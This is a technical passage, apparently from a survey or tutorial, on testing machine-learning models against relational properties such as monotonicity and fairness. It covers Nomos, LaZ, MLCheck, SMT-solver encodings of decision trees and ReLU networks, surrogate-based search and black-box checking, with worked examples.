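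Comparing totals is more lenient than comparing games one by one. With one seed, the policy might land from the harder start and crash from the easier one, and do the reverse with another seed. The totals are then equal and the test passes, even though the first seed would violate a 2-safety rule applied to each seed separately.

Enişer distinguishes an avoidable failure with one seed from a policy that is more likely to fail than an optimal policy. If a policy succeeds with six of ten seeds from the harder start but only five from the easier one, it violates the 20-safety property, and anyone can reproduce the violation with the same ten seeds. The result is still weak evidence about how the policy performs over all seeds.

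### Conditions written for a solver

MLCheck, the tool of Sharma and colleagues, has a specification language that looks similar but works differently. Its users write Python code that calls two functions, `Assume` for the precondition and `Assert` for the postcondition. Individual fairness for a sensitive feature `s` can look like this, where `mut` is the model under test and `f_size` is the number of features:

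```
Assume('x[i] != y[i]', s)
for j in range(f_size):
    if j != s:
        Assume('x[i] == y[i]', j)
Assert('mut.predict(x) == mut.predict(y)')
```

The conditions are in quotation marks because x and y have no values when this code runs, so Python could not evaluate them. MLCheck translates each string into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. The argument after the string supplies the value of `i`. For a model with 13 features, the code above produces 13 conditions on the inputs, one per feature.

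In Nomos, `requires` filters pairs the program has already generated. MLCheck's `Assume` describes the pairs the solver should look for, so users don't have to write code that makes y from x. But MLCheck must be able to translate everything in a condition into a formula. Nomos can call any Python function, including one that plays a whole game of LunarLander. To use the same property in MLCheck, you would have to express the game's simulator as formulas. MLCheck also excludes stochastic properties, while Nomos can handle some random behaviour by fixing the seeds.

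A mistake in a specification can be hard to see in either language. As printed, Sharma and colleagues' fairness example loops over `range(0, f_size - 1)`, which in Python stops one feature too early and leaves the last feature free to differ. If that feature were income, a man and a woman with different incomes could count as a violation of fairness. Their formula for a model with four features constrains all four, so this is probably a slip in the printed code.

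### What 5,000 tests per property found

Christakis and colleagues tried Nomos on nine models from seven data sets and games, covering tables, images, speech, text and control. They wrote 32 properties and ran 5,000 tests for each, repeating everything with ten random seeds. Of the 32 properties, 26 were violated by at least one model.

For the two tabular data sets, COMPAS and GermanCredit, they trained a neural network and a decision tree. The table gives the average number of distinct violations per 5,000 tests for some of the properties. The first six rows are for COMPAS and the last four for GermanCredit, whose models decide whether someone should get credit.

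| Change to the input | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| More felonies | 42.9 | 3.5 |
| Fewer felonies | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| More misdemeanours | 619.7 | 0.0 |
| Fewer misdemeanours | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| More prior offences | 0.5 | 90.0 |
| Fewer prior offences | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| Larger credit requested | 0.0 | 122.3 |
| Smaller credit requested | 0.0 | 75.4 |
| Promotion at work | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| Demotion at work | 2.0 | 0.0 |

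The two COMPAS models are almost equally accurate, at 74% for the network and 72% for the tree, but their failure rates differ by feature. Adding misdemeanours lowered the network's predicted risk in about one test in eight. It never lowered the tree's, possibly only because the tree hardly uses that feature. The tree failed more often than the network in the tests on prior offences.

The rows come in pairs, and the two properties in each pair are equivalent as requirements on all inputs. Suppose the model predicts a high risk for someone with 2 felonies and a medium risk for the same person with 5. These two predictions violate both properties, because going from 2 felonies to 5 lowers the predicted risk and going from 5 to 2 raises it. Yet the network has 619.7 violations for more misdemeanours and only 4.0 for fewer.

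The difference must come from how the program picks its pairs. A likely explanation is that adding up to ten misdemeanours often produces a person unlike anyone in the training data, and the network's predictions are less reliable for such people. Removing misdemeanours usually produces a more typical person, and is impossible for someone who has none.

Christakis and colleagues attribute the lack of violations for six properties partly to features that the models hardly use and partly to sufficient training data. But one of the six, the property for fewer felonies, is false for both models, since the tests with more felonies refuted it. The tests with fewer felonies never started from people who would have revealed a violation. The same applies to a property about people who stop being classed as violent reoffenders. Counting each mirrored pair once leaves 19 different requirements, of which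 the models violated 17.

The same effect is larger in LunarLander, where lowering the ground produced 124.5 violations and raising it produced 3,334.5, or two-thirds of the tests. A violation count thus depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the model, so ranking models by it is risky unless they are tested on the same inputs.

Small averages also matter. The average of 0.5 violations for the network and prior offences means five violations over ten runs of 5,000 tests, so at least half of those runs found none. A tester who ran the program once could easily have concluded that the network had no such fault.

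### Skipping calls that cannot change the verdict

Running 5,000 tests took a few seconds for a decision tree and 5 to 20 minutes for most of the networks, with 93% to 99% of that time spent on calls to the model. LunarLander took up to 2.5 hours, and BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, took up to 13 hours. Testers who use a commercial model may also have to pay for each call.

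In *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) observe that many of these calls are unnecessary. If the model predicts a low risk for the first criminal in the felony example, the prediction for the second cannot be lower, so the test is certain to pass. Their extension of Nomos, LaZ, detects such cases and skips the remaining calls.

LaZ requires the user to declare the model's possible return values in the specification, with a line such as `returns play [0,1]`. Before each call, LaZ computes the range of final values still possible for each relevant variable. It then checks whether the verdict is already certain, which is the case if the postcondition is true throughout those ranges or false throughout them.

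Isychev and colleagues illustrate this with LunarLander. After 15 of the 20 games, the policy has won 6 from the harder start and 2 from the easier one. Two games from the harder start and three from the easier one remain, each worth 0 or 1:

```
wins_hard = 6 + 2 * [0,1] = [6,8]
wins_easy = 2 + 3 * [0,1] = [2,5]
```

The easier start can reach at most 5 wins, and the harder start already has 6, so the postcondition is bound to fail. LaZ skips the last five games and reports a violation. The fifteenth game must have been a win from the harder start. LaZ could not have stopped before that game, because the harder start then led 5 to 2 with three games left from each start, and a 5–5 draw was still possible.

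The order of the calls can matter a lot. In the MNIST example, the postcondition is true whenever the model classifies the sharp image correctly, whatever it predicts for the blurred one. The model is 98% accurate, so calling it on the sharp image first makes the second call unnecessary nearly every time. Calling it on the blurred image first saves a call only when that prediction is wrong. LaZ tries every order during the first 10% of the tests and uses the fastest for the rest.

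Isychev and colleagues compared LaZ with Nomos on the same 32 properties, with 1,000 tests per property and five random seeds. LaZ found as many violations as Nomos and ran a median of 33% more tests per second. It was 4% to 60% faster on 31 properties and 2% slower on the other one. Trying different orders was worth the time overall. A version that kept the specification's order was up to 10% faster on 21 properties, where skipping the trial phase saved time, but up to 46% slower on the other 11.

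The savings varied with the model. On MNIST, LaZ skipped 46.8% of the calls, close to the 50% maximum for a property that compares two runs and always needs at least one. That alone could have made testing almost 1.9 times as fast, but the analysis took up a third of the testing time. On BipedalWalker, LaZ skipped only 4.3%. It needs more games to reach a verdict when the scores from the two starts are even, and if the robot wins every game from both starts, LaZ can skip at most one call in 20.

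### Verdicts other than pass and fail

A single violation refutes a Nomos property. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that this standard is of little use for large language models, because some failures are inevitable with so many possible prompts. A specification in their language, also called Lumos, describes a probability distribution over prompts. The tool draws prompts independently from this distribution, counts the acceptable answers and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable answer. For example, if 100 out of 100 answers are acceptable, the standard method gives a 95% interval from about 96.4% to 100%.

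Lumos can therefore express requirements such as "at least 99% of answers are safe", which no fixed number of runs can refute. It can also express relational requirements, including fairness. In one experiment by Chaudhary and colleagues, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave safe answers at most 10% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. This figure holds only for the distribution of scenes they specified.

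For models that simulate physical systems, a relation between two outputs may hold only under certain physical conditions. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes writing a card for each relation to record its transformation, thresholds and exclusions. The possible verdicts include "inconclusive" and "outside the relation's domain" as well as pass and fail. A Nomos user can exclude cases outside the domain with `requires`, but only if they think of them in advance. Otherwise, the program will report violations where the relation was not supposed to hold.

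In all these languages, the user decides what to require. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes the requirements from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how their models behave. Two system cards contained 56 safety claims, of which 29 were specific and externally observable enough to test by prompting the model.

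## Turning a model and a property into a question for an SMT solver

Random testing checks one pair of inputs at a time, so it can run for hours and still miss a violation that few pairs reveal. Sharma and colleagues designed MLCheck to search with an SMT solver instead, which requires translating both the model and the conditions in the specification into a formula. MLCheck translates a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the model under test, but the translation works the same way for any decision tree or small neural network.

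### What an SMT solver does

An SMT solver takes a formula containing variables and determines whether any values of the variables make it true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and the theory that matters here is arithmetic. Take these three conditions on the numbers x and y:

```
x < 2
x + y > 5
y < 3  or  y > 10
```

A solver would return "satisfiable" and values that satisfy the constraints, such as x = 1 and y = 11. Without the option y > 10, it would return "unsatisfiable", because x < 2 and y < 3 keep the sum below 5.

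Solvers typically pick an option from each "or" and check whether the resulting inequalities have a common solution. If the solver picks y < 3 in this example, it reaches a contradiction and has to try y > 10 instead. It also records which inequalities caused the contradiction, so it can skip every other combination that contains them. This can save a lot of work in a formula with hundreds of "or"s.

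If the arithmetic is linear, meaning that the formula multiplies variables only by constants, the solver can always reach an answer given enough time and memory. In practice it may run out of either. For some harder kinds of arithmetic, it may also stop and return "unknown".

Many solvers read the same language, SMT-LIB, which puts the operator first, so that `(<= a b)` means a ≤ b. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) credits SMT-LIB with a central role in making solvers and other tools work together. MLCheck translates its formulas into SMT-LIB and passes them to the solver Z3.

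### One copy of the model per input

A property says that all inputs meeting the precondition also meet the postcondition. A solver looks for values that exist, so the tester has to ask it the opposite question: are there inputs that meet the precondition and break the postcondition? For two runs, the formula is:

```
    y1 = M(x1)
and y2 = M(x2)
and pre(x1, x2)
and not post(x1, x2, y1, y2)
```

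The top two lines are two copies of the model's formula. They contain the same rules but have separate variables, which MLCheck distinguishes by number. A k-safety property needs k copies.

If the formula is satisfiable, the values the solver returns are a counterexample, a set of inputs on which the encoded model breaks the property. When the encoded model is a surrogate, the counterexample is only a candidate, and the tester still has to run it on the model under test. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the encoded model has the property for all inputs, even if there are infinitely many.

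An answer of "unsatisfiable" can also result from a mistake, because a contradictory formula is unsatisfiable whatever the model does. The formula is contradictory if no inputs can meet the precondition, as with the forms on which yearly income has to be twelve times monthly income, or if the model's encoding contradicts itself. As printed, Sharma and colleagues' constraints for a decision tree assert the prediction of every leaf at once, which is impossible if two leaves predict different classes. Their tool must have included the missing condition that the input reaches the leaf, since it found many counterexamples. A tester can catch such mistakes by first checking that the query is satisfiable without the negated postcondition.

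The copying technique comes from computer security, where it is called self-composition. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk introduced it in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004) to check that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. Their journal version (2011) describes how to combine a program with a renamed copy of itself, which turns the requirement into a safety property of the combined program. Programmers can then check that property with standard methods instead of a special type system for each programming language and security policy. Terauchi and Aiken generalised the approach in 2005. Individual fairness is the same requirement, with a sensitive feature such as sex in place of the secret input and the loan decision in place of the public output.

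Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, applied the idea to neural networks by building a "product network" from two copies of a network. If W is the table of weights in one layer, the corresponding layer of the product network has the weights

```
W  0
0  W
```

where the zeros keep the copies from affecting each other. An extra output gives 0 if both copies predict the same class and 1 if they don't. A question about two runs of the original network thus becomes a question about one run of the product network, which an existing verifier for one-run properties can answer.

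### The loan tree as a formula

Sharma and Wehrheim print a complete query for the loan tree. It has no variable for children, because the tree ignores that feature, and it writes the three loans that the tree can predict as no = 0, medium = 1 and high = 2. Translated from SMT-LIB into ordinary notation, the first copy of the tree is:

```
contract1 <  10 and income1 <  30  =>  class1 = 0
contract1 <  10 and income1 >= 30  =>  class1 = 2
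contract1 >= 10 and income1 <  50  =>  class1 = 1
contract1 >= 10 and income1 >= 50  =>  class1 = 2
```

The arrow means "implies". Each line describes a leaf, and every applicant fits exactly one line, which determines their class. If a programmer left out a line, the solver could assign any class to the applicants at that leaf and report violations that the tree doesn't have.

The second copy has the same four lines with 2 in place of 1 in the variable names. The property completes the query:

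```
contract1 <= contract2 and income1 = income2
not (class1 <= class2)
```

This query describes a violation of weak monotonicity in contract length. Z3 returned "satisfiable" and the same pair as before, two people who each have an income of 30. The model gives "high" for the one with a contract of 9 and "medium" for the one with a contract of 10.

Other pairs satisfy the query too. The violations are exactly the pairs with equal incomes from 30 to under 50 in which the shorter contract is under 10 and the longer one is at least 10. If both contracts are under 10, or both are at least 10, equal incomes lead to the same leaf and the same loan. Otherwise, the longer contract raises the loan from "no" to "medium" for incomes under 30, lowers it from "high" to "medium" for incomes from 30 to under 50, and leaves it at "high" for incomes of 50 or more.

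The solver may return any of these pairs, including some that make no sense. The query declares the contract to be a whole number, which rules out 9.5 but not −5. To exclude that, a tester can add `contract1 >= 0`. MLCheck has an option for such limits, but Sharma and colleagues left it off in their experiments.

To test weak monotonicity in income, the tester changes one line:

```
income1 <= income2 and contract1 = contract2
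```

This query is unsatisfiable. If both contracts are under 10, the tree predicts "no" below an income of 30 and "high" from 30 upwards. For the loan to fall, the first applicant would have to earn at least 30 and the second less than 30, but the query requires the second to earn at least as much as the first. If both contracts are 10 or more, the same contradiction arises at an income of 50. The solver has thus proved that the tree is weakly monotone in income for every possible income and contract. Deleting `contract1 = contract2` would change the property to strong monotonicity and make the query satisfiable again.

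The labels on the original query don't match its formula. Sharma and Wehrheim describe it in the text as a test of weak monotonicity in income and in the caption as a test of strong monotonicity. But the printed formula requires equal incomes and lets the contract length increase, so it tests weak monotonicity in contract length. A query for weak monotonicity in income would have had no solution to print.

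### Comparing leaves without a solver

A single decision tree doesn't need a solver for this. Each leaf covers a box, which is made up of an interval of values for each feature. A program can compute all the boxes in one pass through the tree, which *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) describes as taking linear time. It can then compare pairs of leaves instead of individual applicants.

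The loan tree has four leaves:

| Leaf | Contract | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 10 | under 30 | no |
| B | under 10 | 30 or more | high |
| C | 10 or more | under 50 | medium |
| D | 10 or more | 50 or more | high |

The four leaves make six pairs. B and D predict the same loan, so they can't violate monotonicity, which leaves five pairs to check. To check weak monotonicity in contract length, the program looks for two applicants with the same income, one at each leaf, where the applicant with the smaller predicted loan has a contract at least as long as the other's. Such applicants exist if the two income intervals overlap and the contract intervals allow that order. The check for income is the same with the two features swapped.

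In this table, the leaf with the larger loan comes first. A pair of leaves violates monotonicity in contract length if the first two answers are both yes, and monotonicity in income if the last two are both yes.

| Leaves | Can incomes be equal? | Can the first contract be no longer? | Can contracts be equal? | Can the first income be no higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A | no | yes | yes | no |
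| B, C | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C, A | yes | no | no | yes |
| D, A | no | no | no | no |
| D, C | no | yes | yes | no |

Only the pair B and C fails the contract-length check, and no pair fails the income check. These results match the solver's, and the overlap between the incomes of B and C gives the range from 30 to under 50 directly.

*Classification Trees for Problems with Monotonicity Constraints* (Potharst and Feelders, 2002) describes a version for trees that should be monotone in every feature. This version compares only the lowest corner of the higher-class leaf's box, where every feature has its minimum value, with the highest corner of the other leaf's box. If any point in the higher-class box lies below any point in the other box, then the lowest corner lies below the highest corner, so the program doesn't have to search inside the boxes.

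A tree with L leaves has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of leaves, so the running time grows with the square of the number of leaves, but it is manageable even for large trees. The largest tree that Sharma and Wehrheim list, trained on census income data, has 4,673 nodes. If every question has two answers, 2,337 of these nodes are leaves, and they form about 2.7 million pairs, which an ordinary laptop can check in seconds.

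### Properties that link several features

Comparing intervals works because weak monotonicity restricts each feature separately. Some requirements don't. Suppose the bank decides that an extra 10 of income should make up for each unit of contract length that an applicant lacks. The solver needs only a new precondition:

```
contract1 >= contract2
income2 - income1 >= 10 * (contract1 - contract2)
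```

The loan tree violates this rule. An applicant with an income of 15 and a contract of 10 gets a "medium" loan, while one with an income of 25 and a contract of 9 gets none. A program that compared the leaves one feature at a time could not check the rule, because the extra income the second applicant needs depends on how much shorter their contract is.

The same applies to rules about valid inputs. If the yearly income on a form has to be twelve times the monthly income, the tester can add `yearly1 = 12 * monthly1` and the same line for the second form, so that the solver considers only valid forms. Checking transitivity takes a third copy of the model. In each case, a programmer could extend the leaf comparison by hand, but would have to write and check new code for every property, whereas with a solver only the property changes.

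### Encoding a neural network

A neural network can also be written as a formula if its neurons are simple enough. The usual choice is a ReLU network. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights and adds the products and a constant called the bias to get a sum s. It then outputs ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise.

Sharma and colleagues describe each neuron with one equation and one choice between two cases. For a neuron with inputs a₁ to aₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b, sum s and output z:

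```
s = w1*a1 + ... + wn*an + b
(s < 0 and z = 0)  or  (s >= 0 and z = s)
```

*MUC-G4* (2025), a method for re-verifying networks after compression, uses the same ingredients. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that the formula's size is proportional to the network's. It also points out that the arithmetic is linear only because the weights are fixed numbers. If the weights were unknown too, the formula would have to multiply unknowns together.

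A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In the formula for this, called arg-max, the model predicts class c if the score of c is at least as high as every other score. If "medium" and "high" tie for the highest score for some applicant, the formula allows either class, so the solver could choose "high" in one copy of the model and "medium" in the other. It would then report that the model is not monotone, with the same applicant as both inputs. Sharma and colleagues ignore ties in their printed version of the formula for simplicity. Wurm resolves them in favour of the class with the lowest number, which a formula can express by also requiring the score of c to be strictly higher than that of every lower-numbered class.

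A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to solve by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Its output is a number, so it needs no arg-max. If p and q are the outputs of the two neurons, the first copy of the network is:

```
(x1 < 0 and p1 = 0)  or  (x1 >= 0 and p1 = x1)
(x1 < 1 and q1 = 0)  or  (x1 >= 1 and q1 = x1 - 1)
y1 = p1 - 2*q1
```

The second copy has 2 in place of 1 in the variable names, and the query ends with `x1 <= x2` and `y1 > y2`. The two choices in each copy give four combinations, but x can't be both below 0 and at least 1, so only three are possible. They correspond to the three straight pieces of the function: f(x) = 0 for x below 0, f(x) = x from 0 to 1, and f(x) = 2 − x from 1 upwards.

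Two copies have 16 combinations of choices. Nine of them are possible, and six remain after adding x1 ≤ x2:

| x1 | x2 | y1 > y2 becomes | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | below 0 | 0 > 0 | none |
| below 0 | 0 to under 1 | 0 > x2 | none |
| below 0 | 1 or more | 0 > 2 − x2 | −1 and 3 |
| 0 to under 1 | 0 to under 1 | x1 > x2 | none |
| 0 to under 1 | 1 or more | x1 > 2 − x2 | 0.5 and 1.8 |
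| 1 or more | 1 or more | 2 − x1 > 2 − x2 | 1 and 2 |

The last row gives the simplest violation. Raising x from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 1 to 2 − 2·1 = 0. For each row, the solver only has to solve a set of linear inequalities, which is fast, so the difficulty is the number of rows.

### How the cases multiply

A network with N neurons has up to 2ᴺ combinations of cases, and k copies have up to 2ᵏᴺ. MLCheck's default surrogate network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so one copy has up to 2²⁰ combinations (about a million) and two copies have up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). Two copies of the tree with 2,337 leaves have only about 5.5 million combinations of leaves, even though that tree is large and the network is tiny.

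Solvers don't have to try every combination, because one contradiction can rule out many of them. They can also remove some choices in advance. Suppose the tester is checking the two-neuron network only for inputs from 0 to 1. The first neuron's sum, x, is then never negative, and the second's, x − 1, is never positive. This settles both choices and reduces the query to x1 ≤ x2 and x1 > x2, which is impossible, so the network is monotone on that range. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver that removes these choices wherever it can prove limits on the neurons' sums, and considers both cases for only some of the remaining neurons at a time.

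Two copies of the same network offer a further saving, because a limit that the solver proves for one copy can also help with the other. Until recently, the standard language for verifying neural networks, VNN-LIB, could not express this. Its first version allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge two copies into one big network, much as Khedr and Shoukry did. Roy and colleagues point out that this prevents a solver from sharing limits between the copies. Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), lets users declare that two networks are the same. For the two-neuron network, a monotonicity query could look like this:

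```
(declare-network low
  (declare-input x1 float32 [1])
  (declare-output y1 float32 [1]))
(declare-network high
  (equal-to low)
  (declare-input x2 float32 [1])
  (declare-output y2 float32 [1]))
(assert (<= x1[0] x2[0]))
(assert (> y1[0] y2[0]))
```

The query contains no weights because the user supplies the network as a separate file. Roy and colleagues name monotonicity as one use for the `equal-to` line. They expect the line to make solvers drastically more efficient, but they report no measurements.

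### Why MLCheck limits its weights

Long decimals slow a solver down. Z3 solves linear inequalities with exact fractions, and a weight stored as approximately 0.1 can be exactly 13421773/134217728. Multiplying and adding such fractions over several layers produces very long numbers. Sharma and colleagues therefore train their surrogate network so that every weight and bias lies between −10 and 10 and has at most three decimal places. Each is then a whole number of thousandths, with 20,001 possible values.

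The limit may make the surrogate a slightly worse imitation of the model under test. The solver may then propose more candidates that aren't violations on the model under test, or miss some real violations. But the limit can't cause a false alarm, because MLCheck runs every candidate on the model under test before reporting it.

Rounding is riskier when the tester encodes the model under test itself and wants a proof. Suppose a model's score for a large loan includes −0.0004 times the applicant's income, and income appears nowhere else. The score falls as income rises, so the model is not monotone. Rounded to three decimals, the weight becomes 0.000, income has no effect, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves monotonicity for the rounded model but not for the one the bank uses. Even without deliberate rounding, a smaller mismatch remains because, as Roy and colleagues note,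 solvers often treat a network's numbers as exact, while the computer that runs it rounds at every step.

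## Searching a decision tree that imitates the model

An SMT solver needs the model's rules as a formula, and a bank that rents its model from a vendor doesn't have those rules. In verification-based testing, Sharma and Wehrheim instead train a decision tree to imitate the model, and the solver searches the tree for pairs of inputs that break the property. They then run each pair on the model itself, because the tree may not match it.

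### The loop

To train the tree, the tester runs inputs through the model and records its predictions as labels. Sharma and Wehrheim generated 90% of these inputs at random and took the other 10% from the training data. They preferred random inputs because earlier research had found that these produced the best imitations. Random inputs also cover combinations missing from the training data, such as a short contract with an income above 30, which appears in none of the bank's five rows. The tree should copy the model's mistakes too, including any absurd loans it grants.

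The rest of the method is a loop, shown here for weak monotonicity:

```
data = inputs labelled with the model's predictions
while fewer than 1,000 pairs tried:
    tree = train a decision tree on data
    candidates = new pairs on which the tree breaks the property
    if there are none: stop, nothing found
    for each pair (x, x') in candidates:
        if M(x) > M(x'): stop, report the violation
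        if tree(x)  != M(x):  add x  to data, labelled M(x)
        if tree(x') != M(x'): add x' to data, labelled M(x')
```

Every false candidate exposes a mistake in the tree. The tree gives x a larger loan than x′ and the model does not, so they must disagree on the loan for at least one of the two applicants. That applicant goes into the data with the model's answer. If the learning algorithm keeps adding questions until the tree fits all its data, the next tree can't repeat the mistake, although it may still be wrong about a very similar applicant.

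### A false candidate and its correction

Suppose the bank's model is the loan tree from before, but the tester can only query it. The property is weak monotonicity in contract length. The labelled applicants include contracts of 8 and 15 but none in between. Tree-learning algorithms commonly place a threshold midway between neighbouring values, here 11.5. The surrogate therefore treats contracts of up to 11 as short, while the model treats contracts of 10 or more as long. Suppose the surrogate is otherwise correct.

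| Round | Income | Contract | Surrogate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11 | high | medium |
| 1 | 30 | 12 | medium | medium |
| 2 | 30 | 9 | high | high |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | medium | medium |

In round 1, the solver returns contracts of 11 and 12. The model gives both applicants "medium", so this candidate is not a real violation. The surrogate misclassified only the applicant with the contract of 11, so the tester adds that applicant to the data as "medium" and retrains. The threshold is now 9.5, midway between 8 and 11, which matches the model for whole-number contracts. In round 2, the solver returns contracts of 9 and 10, and the model's outputs confirm the violation.

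The original surrogate could also have led to a real violation, because both it and the model predict "high" for a contract of 9 and "medium" for a contract of 12. A surrogate with the wrong threshold can still lead to a real violation if the solver returns a pair with one value below both the surrogate's and the model's thresholds and the other above both.

### Getting many candidates from one

Training a new tree after every false candidate would be slow, so Sharma and Wehrheim collect a batch of candidates first. They start with one pair from the solver and vary it in two ways.

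The tester can get more candidates by forbidding values that the solver has already returned. In round 1, the tester could add `contract1 != 11` and run the solver again. The solver might return 10, which is also a false candidate, or 9, which gives a real violation without any retraining. The tester does this once for each feature of each applicant, so a tree that uses n features gives up to 2n more candidates. These candidates tend to be similar to the original. When Sharma and Wehrheim forbade a contract of 9, the solver returned 8, and then 7. Most such pairs reach the same two leaves of the tree, leaving other leaves untested.

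The other way is to negate a condition on one applicant's path through the tree. This idea comes from concolic testing, which runs a program on a concrete input, records the conditions at each branch, and asks a solver for an input that takes a different branch. In round 2, the applicant with a contract of 9 reached their leaf because their contract was under 10 and their income was at least 30. The other applicant's contract was at least 10 and their income was under 50. Negating these conditions one at a time gives four new queries:

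| Added condition | Weak monotonicity in contract | Strong monotonicity in contract |
|---|---|---|
| contract1 ≥ 10 | no candidate | income 50 gets "high", income 30 gets "medium", both with contract 10 |
| income1 < 30 | no candidate | no candidate |
| contract2 < 10 | no candidate | income 30 gets "high", income 20 gets "no", both with contract 9 |
| income2 ≥ 50 | no candidate | no candidate |

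Strong monotonicity lets the two applicants' incomes differ, so the solver can send each applicant to a different part of the tree. The two new candidates and the original cover every pair of leaves that can violate this property. For weak monotonicity, negating conditions produces no new candidates, because the applicants must have equal incomes and moving one past an income threshold moves the other too.

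Sharma and Wehrheim explain their experimental results the same way. Negating conditions generally worked better for strong monotonicity, and forbidding values generally worked better for weak monotonicity. Their algorithm uses both methods in every round.

### User-written properties and neural surrogates

MLCheck uses the same loop for any property that users write with `Assume` and `Assert`. Sharma and colleagues use the term "augmentation" for the step that produces extra candidates.

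For other k-safety properties, a false candidate also shows that the surrogate and the model disagree on at least one of the k inputs, because otherwise the candidate would break the postcondition on the model too. For example, if the surrogate predicts that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, but the model's predictions contain no such cycle, the surrogate must differ from the model on at least one of the three comparisons.

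MLCheck users can choose a small neural network as the surrogate instead of a tree. This helps when a prediction depends on many features, because a tree tests one feature at a time. Suppose a model approves anyone who answers "yes" to at least 50 of 100 questions. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves checks only ten answers for each prediction, whereas a neural network can add up all 100 in a single neuron. But the solver usually has to check many more cases for a network than for a tree.

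A behaviour that appears only for rare inputs can be hard for any surrogate to learn. One example is a trojan, a hidden behaviour planted in a model and triggered by a particular input pattern. If the trigger is a fixed combination of 20 yes-or-no features, only about one random input in a million contains it, so the labelled data will almost certainly have no example of the trojan. A tester who suspects a particular trigger can get around this by labelling inputs that contain it.

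### When the surrogate misses the fault

The loop stops as soon as the surrogate satisfies the property, even if the model does not. For 7 of the 90 models that Sharma and Wehrheim tested, the first tree was already monotone, so the solver found no candidates. That result alone doesn't show whether those models were monotone.

A narrow fault can easily cause this. Suppose the bank repairs its loan model to give applicants with short contracts "medium" for incomes from 30 to under 50, but the repair misses incomes from 30 to under 31, where they still get "high". If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and contracts are whole numbers from 0 to 40, about one random applicant in 410 falls in this strip. A sample of 300 random applicants has a 48% chance of containing no one in the strip. A surrogate trained on such a sample would probably predict "medium" across the strip, and the solver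 would then prove that the surrogate is monotone in contract length.

A surrogate can also differ from the model on inputs that lie between the labelled ones. In Sharma and Wehrheim's experiments, random methods found violations in nine models where verification-based testing found none. All nine came from two data sets, ERA and ESL, on which the models had low accuracy even for their training data. Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that these data sets are hard to generalise from and that the trees generalised differently from the models. Both data sets have only four features, so a large number of features can't explain the missed violations.

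A surrogate's fidelity to a model is the share of test inputs on which the two agree. The decision-tree surrogates in *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) had an average fidelity of about 92%. The paper uses each tree to generate inputs that follow as many different paths through it as possible. These inputs covered about 51% more paths than ordinary test data.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee good candidates. The loan surrogate with its threshold at 11.5 has a fidelity of about 98%, assuming the same spread of incomes and contracts as before. It is wrong only for contracts of 10 and 11 with incomes under 50, yet the solver's first candidate included one of these applicants. The solver searches for violations of the property in the surrogate, and some of those violations exist only because the surrogate is wrong.

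### Black-box checking

Before this loop was used on learned models, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) designed a version in *Black Box Checking* for systems such as telephone switches, which users may have to test without seeing the design. They assume that the system is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states in response to inputs. An algorithm learns an automaton from experiments on the system, and a model checker searches it for a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. The tester then tries this sequence on the system. If the system behaves as the learned automaton predicted, the tester has found an error in the system. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the sequence to improve the automaton.

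When the learned automaton satisfies the property, Peled and colleagues compare it with the system on further input sequences. They first assume that the system has no more states than the automaton, then allow one more, and so on up to a known limit of n states. If they find a difference, they learn a new automaton and check the property again. If they reach n and still find no difference, they have proved that the system satisfies the property.

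This proof can take an enormous number of experiments. Peled and colleagues describe a system with n states that works like a combination lock, with an error that appears only after one exact sequence of n − 1 inputs. With ten possible inputs, there are 10⁴ sequences to try for five states and 10²⁰ for 21 states.

A loan model that accepts any real number as an income is not a finite automaton, so this proof doesn't apply to it. But after the surrogate passes, a tester can still compare it with the model on new random inputs and retrain it if they disagree. In the narrow fault example, another 1,000 random applicants would have a 91% chance of including someone in the strip.

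A learned automaton can reveal a violation long before it is complete, because it only has to be right about the behaviour that breaks the property and can be badly wrong about the rest. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that most users of these methods run the model checker only on the final automaton. The researchers instead checked every intermediate automaton, using 77 benchmark models of network protocols and embedded controllers. Where the whole system could be learned, this found violations with an average of 3% of the queries that full learning needed. For one system with 3,966 states, automata averaging 14 states revealed violations of 5 of its 17 properties.

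### From automata to decision trees

Pellen and colleagues credit Karl Meinke with the name "learning-based testing" for methods that alternate between testing a system and learning a model of it. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, trace the idea further back to Weyuker's work in the early 1980s, which treated testing as a form of inference in which a good set of tests contains enough information to reconstruct the program's behaviour.

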